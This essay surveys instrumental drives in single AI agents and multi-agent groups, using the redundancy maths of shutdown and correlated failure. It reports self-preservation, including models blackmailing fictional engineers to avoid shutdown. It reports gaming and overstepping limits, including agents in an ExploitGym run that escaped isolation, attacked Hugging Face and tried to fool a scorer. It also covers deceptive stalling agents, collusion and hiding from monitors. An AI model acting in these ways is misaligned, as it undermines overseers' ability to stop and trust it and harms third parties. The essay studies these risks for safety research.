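# Instrumental Drives in Groups of Cooperating AI Agents and in Single Agents

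## Instrumental drives, and what counts as a cooperating group

An instrumental drive is a tendency to seek something, such as survival or resources, because it helps with many final goals. The idea comes from the theory of artificial agents and for most of its history described one machine acting alone. Developers now also run AI agents in groups, partly so that no single failure stops or corrupts the whole system. It is much less clear how a lone agent's drives would carry over to such a group.

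An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve a final goal. For a robot built to win chess games, winning is the final goal. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, because the robot can't win without power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro makes the argument in much this form in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

Suppose the robot wins ten games a day and has 100 days left to play, so it expects 1,000 wins. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an engineer will permanently unplug it before the first game, it expects only 950. Removing that risk is worth 50 games, so the robot has an incentive to do it if it takes less than five days of playing time. The calculation doesn't involve fear of death, and it would be the same for a robot that played checkers. It assumes that nobody else wins those games once the robot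 is off, which may not hold in a group.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a set of such tendencies. He called them drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, began his argument with self-improvement. An agent that can rewrite its own code gains from a better algorithm for the whole of its future, so few actions benefit it as much. Rewriting is also dangerous by the agent's own standards, because a mistake that altered its goal would last just as long. The agent therefore has reason to study itself closely first, and to write its goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. It also has reason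 to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and a clever rival can take its money along the way. At the limit, Omohundro argued, the agent acts to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

The next drive is goal preservation. The agent judges every future by its current goal, so a future in which it pursues something else usually looks worse. If someone tries to make the chess robot value checkers too, it resists, because it would play less chess. The agent also protects itself, by the same reasoning as in the power switch example. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so the agent has reason to acquire them and use them efficiently. In a later version of the argument, *Rational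 agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says more bluntly that nothing in the robot's utility function counts against killing a person who keeps trying to unplug it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the list into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only if its goal extends some way into the future and it can help achieve that goal by continuing to exist. Even with those conditions, the claim about survival has critics. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher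 J. Dmitri Gallow would not give better than even odds that an agent with randomly drawn desires promotes its own survival.

Whether an agent has reason to enhance its own cognition depends on its circumstances. According to Bostrom, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain. A group member that can always consult a stronger colleague may similarly have little need of its own intelligence.

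Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, gave the part about resources a mathematical form. They divide the universe into n regions and let the agent's utility be a sum over them:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region when Uᵢ has the same value whatever happens there. Suppose a plan gathers nothing from such a region, but the agent could act there in a way that returns every resource it uses and yields something extra. Adding that action to the plan does not lower the agent's utility, because the agent does not care about the region and its actions elsewhere remain possible. If the extra resources allow a better result anywhere else, the agent strictly prefers to take them, so its indifference does not protect the region. The two authors admit that readers who already find Omohundro's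 argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. A more serious limit for the study of groups is that only one agent in the model makes any choices.

### Drives, instincts and imitation

Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people do it for good instrumental reasons, since it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. An instrumental drive in an AI system need not involve any more feeling than filing a tax return does. It also need not be inborn, since an agent can arrive at it by working out consequences.

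This makes the behaviour hard to interpret, because an AI model can resist shutdown for different reasons. It may have worked out that it cannot finish its task when off, which is an instrumental reason, or it may value staying on as a final goal, as most people value their lives. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, notes that these two motives can produce much the same conduct, and proposes to distinguish them by measuring patterns in the agent's internal states. He reports 100 per cent accuracy on gridworld agents, which are simple programs that move about a simulated grid. However, he knew the true objective of each of those agents in advance, and nobody knows the true objectives of a large language model.

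Training can also instil the behaviour directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on text in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. The researchers then tested the models in 36 scenarios, such as shutdown and replacement, with a second model as interviewer and a third scoring the transcripts from 1 to 10. In one transcript that scored 8, the model clearly advocated for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive. The training text also supplied instrumental arguments for continuation, such as the loss of accumulated context and unfinished work, so a model can repeat these arguments without having derived them from a goal.

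Such drives may also come from imitation. *Teaching Claude why*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes experiments from 2025 in which models from several developers blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. Anthropic later considered three possible reasons why Claude did this. Its training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such acts, or some other part of its training might have generalised badly. Or its safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar scene the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text. Anthropic now thinks the gaps were largely responsible. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company points to internet writing and fiction that portray AI systems as deceptive, power-hungry and intent on survival.

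Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the behaviour in the same experiments to instrumental convergence, a side effect of competent goal pursuit. Yet Chin cites an Anthropic result that fits imitation at least as well, in which training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI cut Claude's blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. The drop does not rule out an instrumental motive either, since the stories may have changed the model's goals without changing the fact that it cannot finish its work when off. Chin also reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, a group that tests whether models allow shutdown. Training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and coding may teach models a habit of getting round obstacles, including shutdown scripts, without any motive to survive.

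In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality of the evidence, which came from few studies or narrow set-ups, and is not an estimate of probability. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), in which a small model picks KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, states that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate any motive.

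A better test would vary whether the robot needs to survive to achieve its goal. If experimenters promised the chess robot a successor that would win the same games, a robot that resisted shutdown only to win those games would no longer have a reason to resist. A robot that valued its own running would still resist, and an imitator would respond to whatever in the scene resembled the stories it had learned from. In a group, agents that could serve as such successors are often already running.

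### What makes several agents a cooperating group

A cooperating group consists of several agents that have separate states and separate actions, communicate, and give some weight to the group's success. An agent's state includes its memory, its current input and whether it is running. One program with a single memory spread over twenty servers is therefore one agent. Twenty copies of a model, each with its own conversation and tools, are twenty agents, since each may know something the others do not and an operator can stop one without stopping the rest. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a danger of this separateness. An AI may start copies of itself on other machines, and the copies may not get the message when someone shuts down the original.

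Members can give weight to the group for different reasons, and three cases need separate treatment.

In a group with a fully shared goal, all members rank outcomes alike. Identical code does not guarantee this. Two copies of a robot with the goal "I win" are opponents when they play each other, because "I" refers to a different robot in each. If the goal is "our team wins as many games as possible", the copies do agree, and a member's survival then matters only for what it adds to the team's total. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that if two AIs have the same goal, the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. The wiki gives no source or calculation for this, and it would hold only if the weaker AI were a hindrance, or at least used more resources than it contributed. The remark is still a fair warning against assuming that every agent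 always has a reason to survive.

Partial group concern is the case in which a member has a task of its own and also cares, to some degree, how the group does. A simple way to write it is

V = T + wG

where T is the value of the member's own task, G is the group's success and w is the weight the member gives it. Think of a coding agent that must finish its own module and has some concern for the release of the whole program. With w = 0.5, it will sacrifice 4 units of its own task only if the group gains more than 8. A colleague with w = 2 would make the same sacrifice for any gain above 2. Members like these can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do.

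The remaining case is cooperation for gain between agents with separate goals. Here w is zero, and the group matters to a member only through its effect on T. Two rival chess robots, for example, might share a training computer because each plays better as a result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to trade and cooperate on these terms as long as doing so yields more than taking the resources by force or otherwise. Waser, whose 2008 paper they cite, was more hopeful, and argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. But cooperation can be useful for nearly every goal and still end when theft would yield more, so Waser's conclusion also requires the premise that theft rarely yields more than cooperation.

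An agent can sometimes escape that problem by changing its own goal. Both Bostrom and Everitt et al. describe an agent that makes keeping its agreements a final goal, and Bostrom adds that the agent lets others verify the change. Partners who could not have relied on its self-interest can then make deals with it. This exception to goal preservation arises only because other agents are present, and it moves a group that cooperates for profit partway towards real group concern.

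### What a drive may protect

A single agent's drives concern its own survival, goal and resources. A member of a group may act to protect itself, other members, or the group, and protecting one may not protect the others. For example, a chess club can outlive all its founders, or it can keep all its members but switch to playing bridge.

| Drive | The acting member | Other members | The group |
|---|---|---|---|
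| Self-protection | Keeps itself running | Keeps a colleague running | Keeps enough members running to carry on |
| Goal preservation | Guards its own goal against change | Guards a colleague's goal | Guards the common aim, if need be against a member |
| Resource acquisition | Gets computing time for itself | Gets it for a colleague | Enlarges the common pool, or adds members |
| Self-improvement | Improves its own code | Improves a colleague's code | Divides the work better, or replaces weak members |

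When one agent becomes many, it is unclear which of these objects each drive applies to. The founding papers contain two partial answers. Omohundro considered a system that has copied itself many times, and granted that losing any one copy then matters less. He still expected each copy to protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Bostrom thought that for software able to duplicate itself exactly, the survival of a particular body or program might not matter much, and that the continuity of the goal could be a large part of what survival means. Much of the difference between these answers depends on whether members can trust each other to keep the same goal. A member that could verify that the others share its goal and will keep it would no longer have Omohundro's reason for putting itself first.

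## Using many agents to avoid a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops or corrupts the whole system. If one AI model plans a task, carries it out and checks the result, that model is a single point of failure. A mistaken belief or a bad aim will affect all three steps, and no other part of the system can detect it. Engineers have long addressed this problem in other machines by adding parts that can cover for one another. For example, an airliner with two engines can land on one. Several groups of researchers now want to take a similar approach with AI agents.

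### Bounded agents with separate roles

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of the proposal in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They call a large model with broad, centralised abilities a monolith, and describe it as a "central point of failure" for safety, robustness and alignment. They propose replacing it with a bounded multi-agent system, in which many deliberately limited agents work together through interfaces people can inspect.

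An agent is bounded, in their sense, when a limit on its information, design, resources or permitted actions keeps it from fully achieving a given set of goals. The limit can be hard, such as a fixed computing budget, or soft, such as a penalty for using too much. They compare two chess programs. One looks up each position in a table of stored games, and the other searches ahead through possible moves. Extra computing time during a game makes the second program stronger but doesn't help the first, which needs more memory. An agent has no instrumental reason to acquire a resource it can't use, so a designer who chooses an agent's limits also influences which resources it has reason to seek.

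Role separation means no single agent has everything needed to do serious harm. Suppose a company assistant can read private customer data, read web pages written by strangers and send messages outside the company. A stranger could hide an instruction in a web page telling the assistant to send out the data. Hyland and colleagues would not give one agent all three abilities. If one agent reads the web and another holds the customer data, the hidden instruction reaches an agent that has no customer data to leak. That agent might still pass the instruction on, so the interface between the two matters. If the web reader can return only a price and a date, it cannot pass on an order to email the customer list. The same principle applies when one agent proposes an action and another approves it.

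The last part of the design is cross-checking, in which agents criticise each other's work and monitors read the messages between them. Hyland and colleagues argue that people can log and read these messages but can't easily interpret the internal activity of a large model. They concede that a group may behave in ways that can't be predicted from its members' behaviour, and that some work, such as open-ended research, does not divide cleanly. They also expect narrow agents to scheme less because such agents are less capable, but they argue for this without an experiment of their own.

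### Orchestrators and institutions

In many systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides up the work. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with unrestricted information and authority would recreate the monolith at a higher level. They suggest limiting it to routing tasks, having several orchestrators check each other, and referring safety-critical decisions to people.

A powerful central agent often works better, so there is a strong temptation to ignore this advice. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents arrange a staff meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own user's calendar. In one set-up, the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the assistants' agents ran on GPT-5.4. When the professor's agent kept a separate memory for each conversation, it could not combine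 the replies, and with seven assistants it failed in all ten runs. With one memory for all its conversations, it succeeded in nine of ten. The assistants' agents never wrote to each other directly, although they could have. The group worked once a single agent could see all the replies together, which is close to the arrangement that Hyland and colleagues warn against.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed building a system as an institution of many agents. The institution's motivation would depend on both its members' motives and how they were organised. A group under a strong dictator could behave as if it had the dictator's will, while a democratic group might behave more as if it had an average of its members' wills. An orchestrator with unlimited authority is in the dictator's position, so if it has a bad aim, the group may pursue that aim however carefully the developers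 limited the other agents.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying more on rules that apply while agents are working. The main part of the proposal is a governance graph, a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the institution records and reviews evidence. Monitors and enforcers apply rewards and penalties so that following the rules becomes each agent's best option. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training agents one at a time is not enough, because agents that each seem well behaved alone can drift into collusion, for instance by dividing a market between them without being told to.

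Penalties deter an agent only if they threaten something it values. They also give it a new instrumental reason to hide from the monitors or win over the enforcers. An institution that relies on penalties therefore needs enforcers that are unlikely to fail in the same way as the agents they watch. Similarly, the value of spare members depends on how unlikely they are to fail in the same way as the members they would replace.

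### What redundancy buys

Suppose a group can do its job as long as at least one of its n members works. Each member fails on its own with probability p, and a shared fault disables all of them at once with probability b. If these failures are otherwise independent, the probability that the group fails is

b + (1 − b)pⁿ

The first term is the chance of the shared fault. The second is the chance that there is no shared fault but all n members fail separately. The table uses p = 0.1. Its last column covers a different kind of group, one that fails if any member fails.

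| Members | One is enough, b = 0 | One is enough, b = 0.01 | One is enough, b = 0.05 | All are needed, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 27.8% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 65.5% |

With a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault, going from one member to three cuts the risk of failure by about a factor of ten. Going from three to ten barely helps, because the group cannot fail less often than the shared fault occurs. To make the group more reliable, the designer then has to reduce the chance of a shared fault.

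The last column shows a problem with combining redundancy and specialisation. A team of ten indispensable specialists fails about two-thirds of the time, and bounding agents and separating their roles tends to produce such specialists. Hyland and colleagues claim that systems are robust when several agents can do the same task, so a bounded system needs spare agents for each role, which use extra computing power.

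A common-cause failure is the simultaneous failure of several parts from a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can defeat redundancy. When the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, models them, it groups components that are alike in their purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because one cause could easily affect them all. Copies of an AI model are alike in most of these ways, since they have the same training and developer, and often the same prompt and servers.

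Hyland and colleagues accept that adding agents usually helps only if the agents fail independently, and they name shared training data and shared tools as threats to that independence. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list as risks both correlated failures among similar agents and errors that spread from one agent to the next. Such spreading can cause even agents that start with nothing in common to fail together.

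### How often models fail together

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model made by Meta. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 would mean no linear relationship between the errors and 1 would mean that the copies always erred on the same questions. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

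N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies with ρ = 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand copies are also equivalent to about 1.4. In practice, markets of 5 to 40 copies answered between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone.

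The correlation fell to about 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also helped. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour preferred answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, the correlation among copies rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. Preference optimisation may therefore make copies of a model worse at catching each other's mistakes.

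Putting these correlations into the redundancy formula gives a rough sense of scale. If each member still fails 10.9 per cent of the time overall, a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a shared-fault probability of about 7.9 per cent, and adding copies cannot bring the group's failure rate below that. At a correlation of 0.40, the minimum is about 4.7 per cent. Mixing models is clearly worthwhile on these figures, but the minimum is still far above the 1 per cent in the table. The correlations come from small models answering two-choice questions, and agents at work may fail together more or less often.

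Larger models do not clearly avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors and concluded that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The formula above gives 1.2 for three models and approaches 1.3 only as the number of models grows.

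A designer could try to choose models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how alike 38 models were by compressing their written answers together, since texts with many patterns in common compress into a smaller file. They then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions. The most different pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs, after correction for chance, though they still failed together more often than chance would predict. The link between difference and shared failure was modest once they accounted for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a working group of agents safer.

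### Crashes, mistakes and bad aims

The redundancy formula fits crashes best, because the other members can detect that a member has stopped, and one of them takes over. A member that is wrong keeps giving answers, so the group has to work out which answers to trust.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the difference between a crash and a wrong answer with a test of 15 models. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer. If the mistaken models had crashed, the group could have used the remaining answers and scored 98.4 per cent. A majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the majority was often wrong.

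Bad aims are even harder to guard against, because one member with a bad aim may be enough to do harm, just as one working member may be enough to finish a job. If each of ten members independently has a 10 per cent chance of a bad aim, the chance that at least one has it is about 65 per cent. Adding members then makes the group more dangerous, unless the others can recognise the bad member and stop it.

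Suppose each member of a group has a 10 per cent chance of having a bad aim, and a member can take a harmful action only if a second member approves it. If their aims are independent, the chance that both are bad is only 1 per cent. But if the bad aim came from training, every copy of the model is likely to have it, and the chance stays near 10 per cent. A copy can still be a useful check when the fault came from one member's input, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that the other copy has not read. Whether two members are independent therefore depends on the fault. Hammond and colleagues also warn that AI systems set up to check each other may collude.

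Discussion can also destroy independence that existed at the start. Begin and colleagues had some agents argue for false answers while the others tried to answer honestly. Debate produced 74 per cent correct answers when one of the ten agents was malicious, but 44 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, when nine were. With nine malicious agents, the betting market did better, at about 60 per cent. Its agents saw only the current price, so a misleading argument had no direct way to spread.

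### One faulty member among honest ones

To test what a single uncooperative member can do, Chugh and colleagues repeated the staff-meeting task in a group chat, but replaced one assistant's agent with one that answered promptly and kept making excuses for why its user could not attend. With three assistants, honest groups had booked the meeting in 90 per cent of runs. With the stalling agent present, groups that ran entirely on GPT-5.4 never booked it, and groups with Claude as the professor's agent booked it in 30 per cent of runs. With five assistants, success fell from 60 to 10 per cent in the GPT-5.4 groups and from 80 to 50 per cent in the mixed groups.

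No agent had crashed, and the other members could have met without the stalling one. The professor's agent, when run on GPT-5.4, often booked the meeting with everyone else and then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. Claude often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide. The instructions did not specify how many people needed to attend or who could postpone. In effect, the agents treated every member as indispensable, so they belong in the last column of the table.

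Other faulty agents used false or misleading messages. In one test, an agent falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled, and the second agent sometimes deleted it even after noting that nobody had verified the claim. In another, several students' agents each asked the professor's agent about a different weekday. The professor's agent revealed details of its calendar in every run, and an adversary who combined the answers could reconstruct the whole week. Each request looked harmless, so a check on any single conversation would probably have missed the plan.

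Byzantine fault tolerance methods keep a network of computers in agreement even if a limited number of them send arbitrary messages. Chugh and colleagues explain that these methods do not carry over directly to AI agents, because they assume that honest members follow an exact protocol. AI agents interpret ordinary language, and a lie about a cancelled appointment is still a valid message. The researchers propose signed identities, records that nobody can secretly alter, and contracts that state how many members must agree and who may postpone. They have not yet tested whether these measures work.

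The agents in these experiments served different people, whose interests partly conflicted. Agents that all served one owner would have fewer reasons to stall or deceive. But honest groups also failed fairly often on tasks that one agent with all the calendars could have solved, so dividing the work added a source of failure even when no agent was faulty.

### Harder to stop without wanting to survive

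Redundancy makes a group harder to shut down. If any one member can carry on the work, the operator has to stop all of them. If each attempt to stop a member has a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the operator has a 73 per cent chance of stopping every member of a group of three and a 35 per cent chance for a group of ten. An attempt can fail even if no member resists, since one of them might never receive the shutdown message.

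File-sharing networks showed the same effect without any AI. Napster kept its index of songs on its own servers and went offline in July 2001 after a court ruling. Gnutella had no central index, so it could keep running when particular computers left, even though it had no drive to survive. Similarly, a program that automatically restarts crashed agents may also restart one that an operator stopped on purpose.

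A shared off switch solves much of the problem of stopping every member. If the switch works 95 per cent of the time, and the operator otherwise has to stop ten members one by one with a 90 per cent chance of success for each, the chance of complete shutdown is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. This is the redundancy formula again, because an off switch is a common-cause failure that the operator controls. The switch is also a single point of failure, since an accident or an attacker could trigger it. A designer who removes shared parts to make the group more reliable, for example by spreading it across several companies' models and servers, may also remove the shared off switch.

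Another option is to give each member a fixed computing budget that only a person can renew. The group then stops when the budgets run out, even if some members never receive an order to stop. But it also stops if the person forgets to renew the budgets.

If a group is hard to stop only because of its structure, it responds to a deliberate shutdown as it would to an accident. Members that receive the order comply, and repairs go no further than the designers intended. If the group had a drive to preserve itself, its behaviour would depend on the threat. For example, members might make extra copies after learning of a planned shutdown. Hyland and colleagues accept that instrumental convergence could arise in a whole system, so a bounded design does not rule out such a drive. But redundancy alone can make a group harder to shut down, even as it weakens each member's reason to survive.

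## Self-preservation: the member and the group

A lone chess robot guards its power supply because nobody else will win its games if it shuts down. In a group, another robot might win them, so whether a member still has a reason to protect itself depends on what the others can do without it and how much it knows about them.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such groups in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a set of people who make separate decisions, may know different things and share one payoff. Because their goal is fully shared, nobody gains by bargaining or misleading a colleague. If the members can also tell each other everything they know, in time and without reducing the payoff, they can do what a single decision-maker with all that information would do. Each member works out the best plan for the team and carries out their own part of it.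 If several plans are equally good, the members must also settle on the same one.

Self-preservation in a team therefore attaches to whatever the goal needs, and a member would protect a more useful colleague before itself.

Limited information changes this even when the goal stays the same. Suppose either of two agents can run a test that gains their team 10 units, but running it ends that agent's run. Each agent's remaining work is worth either 2 units or 8, with equal probability, and each knows only its own figure. If they can compare figures, the agent whose remaining work is worth less runs the test, and the team gains 6.5 units on average. If they can't, the best rule is for each to run the test only when its remaining work is worth 2 units, and the average gain falls to 5.5. A quarter of the time, both figures are 2, so both agents run the test and the team loses the second agent's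 work without gaining anything more. Another quarter of the time, both figures are 8 and neither agent runs it.

A team can also get stuck with a worse rule. Suppose the first agent always runs the test and the second never does, which gains 5 units on average. Neither agent can improve on this alone, because there would be no test if the first stopped, and a second test would add nothing. Marschak and Radner distinguished rules like this, which no member can improve alone, from the rule that is best for the team. So a team may keep sacrificing the wrong member even though each member is doing the best it can for the shared goal.

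### What the loss of one member costs

For n interchangeable members, any one of which can do the job, the redundancy formula without shared faults gives a chance of success of 1 − pⁿ. With one member fewer, the chance is 1 − pⁿ⁻¹. The loss of that member therefore costs

(1 − pⁿ) − (1 − pⁿ⁻¹) = pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)

The member makes a difference only when it works, which has probability 1 − p, and all the others fail, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹. Losing the whole group removes the entire chance of success, 1 − pⁿ.

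| Members | Losing one, p = 0.5 | Losing all, p = 0.5 | Losing one, p = 0.9 | Losing all, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.066 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.039 | 0.651 |

At p = 0.5, losing a lone agent lowers the probability of success by 0.5. In a group of five, losing one member lowers it by 0.031, a sixteenth as much, while losing all five lowers it by 0.969, almost twice as much as losing the lone agent. If success is worth 100 units, the group should spend at most 3.1 units to save one member but up to 96.9 to save all five.

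The change is smaller when the job is hard. At p = 0.9, most members fail and another attempt is still useful, so the loss from removing one member of a group of ten is 39 per cent of the loss from removing a lone agent.

Each further loss also reduces the group's chance of success by more than the one before. If the group of five loses its members one after another at p = 0.5, its chance of success falls by about 0.031, 0.063, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. A group with a shared goal should therefore barely resist the first shutdown and resist the last one most. An operator who tests such a group by switching off one member might see no resistance and wrongly conclude that the group would accept a complete shutdown.

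A member's beliefs about the others matter as much as how many there are. Suppose one of the five loses contact and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other four are gone. The expected harm to the shared goal from its own loss is now 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.031, or about 0.125, four times the earlier figure. The result is the same if it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the others have abandoned the goal. Omohundro expects copies to protect themselves for this reason, which suggests that cutting communication between members could strengthen their self-preservation.

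If the group can start a replacement using few resources, losing a member sets it back by no more than those resources. The group then has more reason to protect the stored copy of the program, and the computers that run it, than to protect any running member.

### Members the group cannot easily spare

The calculation assumes that one success is enough. That assumption doesn't hold for a team of chess robots whose goal is to win as many games as possible. If each robot plays ten games a day and no robot can take over another's games, then when one robot is lost, the team loses all the games it would have won, however large the team is. Each robot therefore has as much reason to protect itself as it would alone. A shared goal weakens self-preservation only when other members can make up for the loss.

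A group cannot easily compensate for losing a specialist. Suppose four interchangeable agents look for a solution and a fifth must check it, and each fails half the time. The group succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 0.469. Losing one searcher lowers this probability by 0.031, but losing the checker lowers it to zero, a drop fifteen times as large. The searchers should therefore protect the checker ahead of themselves, and the checker should protect itself, even though none of them values its survival for its own sake.

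A coordinator's value to the group is the difference between what the group achieves with it and what it achieves without it. That difference may be large if the others would duplicate each other's work for days, or small if a colleague can take over in an hour. A member that knows something the others don't is also valuable to the group, but once it shares what it knows, the group can do without it. A member whose only goal is the shared one should share its knowledge even though doing so makes it replaceable, while a member that also aims to survive has a reason to withhold it.

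Members with tasks of their own are another exception. In the earlier formula, V = T + wG, the value T of a member's own task does not shrink when the group grows. Suppose the task is worth 10 units and w is 0.5, in the group of five whose success is worth 100. The member's own loss costs it 10 + 0.5 × 3.1, or about 11.6 units, and nearly all of that comes from its own task. It will give up its task for the group only if

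wb > c

where b is the benefit to the group and c is what the member gives up.

### Hamilton's rule and copied software

Biologists will recognise this inequality from the work of William Hamilton. In 1964, he showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when rb > c, where b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, c is the number the helper loses, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the two are to share the gene than two random members of the population. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins, so if helping a full sibling means losing one offspring, the sibling must have more than two extra for the gene to spread. The rule helps to explain why worker bees raise their mother's young instead of their own, and why cells in a body die when the rest of the body benefits.

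Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread over generations, and it works because the relatives who receive help have offspring that carry the gene. When one copy of an AI model helps another, no new copies appear as a result, because the developer decides how many to run, usually for other reasons. If all the copies are identical, there is also no variation for selection to act on. Setting relatedness (r) to 1 for copies therefore does not justify predicting that each will sacrifice itself whenever the others gain more than it loses.

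Agents with identical code can still have different goals, as in the example of the two robots that each want "I win", and models from different companies can share a goal without sharing code. When an agent decides whether to help another, w plays the role that r plays in Hamilton's rule, and copying the agent does not by itself make w equal to 1.

Training is more like natural selection than copying is, because it strengthens whatever behaviour the developer rewards. If developers reward agents for what a team achieves, the agents may learn to help any agent they meet, related or not.

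### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents had to choose between their own tasks and a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

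Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They read the agents' messages together with their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for a way to get credit anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed an automated scorer would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen such an answer "poisoned". Much of their joint work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about the scorer or fool it.

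As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not used a check of this kind, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. The agents had taken the idea of such a check from a research paper about the test. Communication helps a team when one member knows something another doesn't, but these agents shared the same mistake, and communicating reinforced it.

The group nearly had a common aim, because a general way of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task. But each agent still had its own task to pass, so what it gained from the joint work could conflict with what the others wanted from it.

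### Agents that risked their own tasks

The conflict was sharpest in what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments", in which an agent tried something that could crash its run or ruin its chance of passing, and the others learned from the result. Some agents ended their own runs this way.

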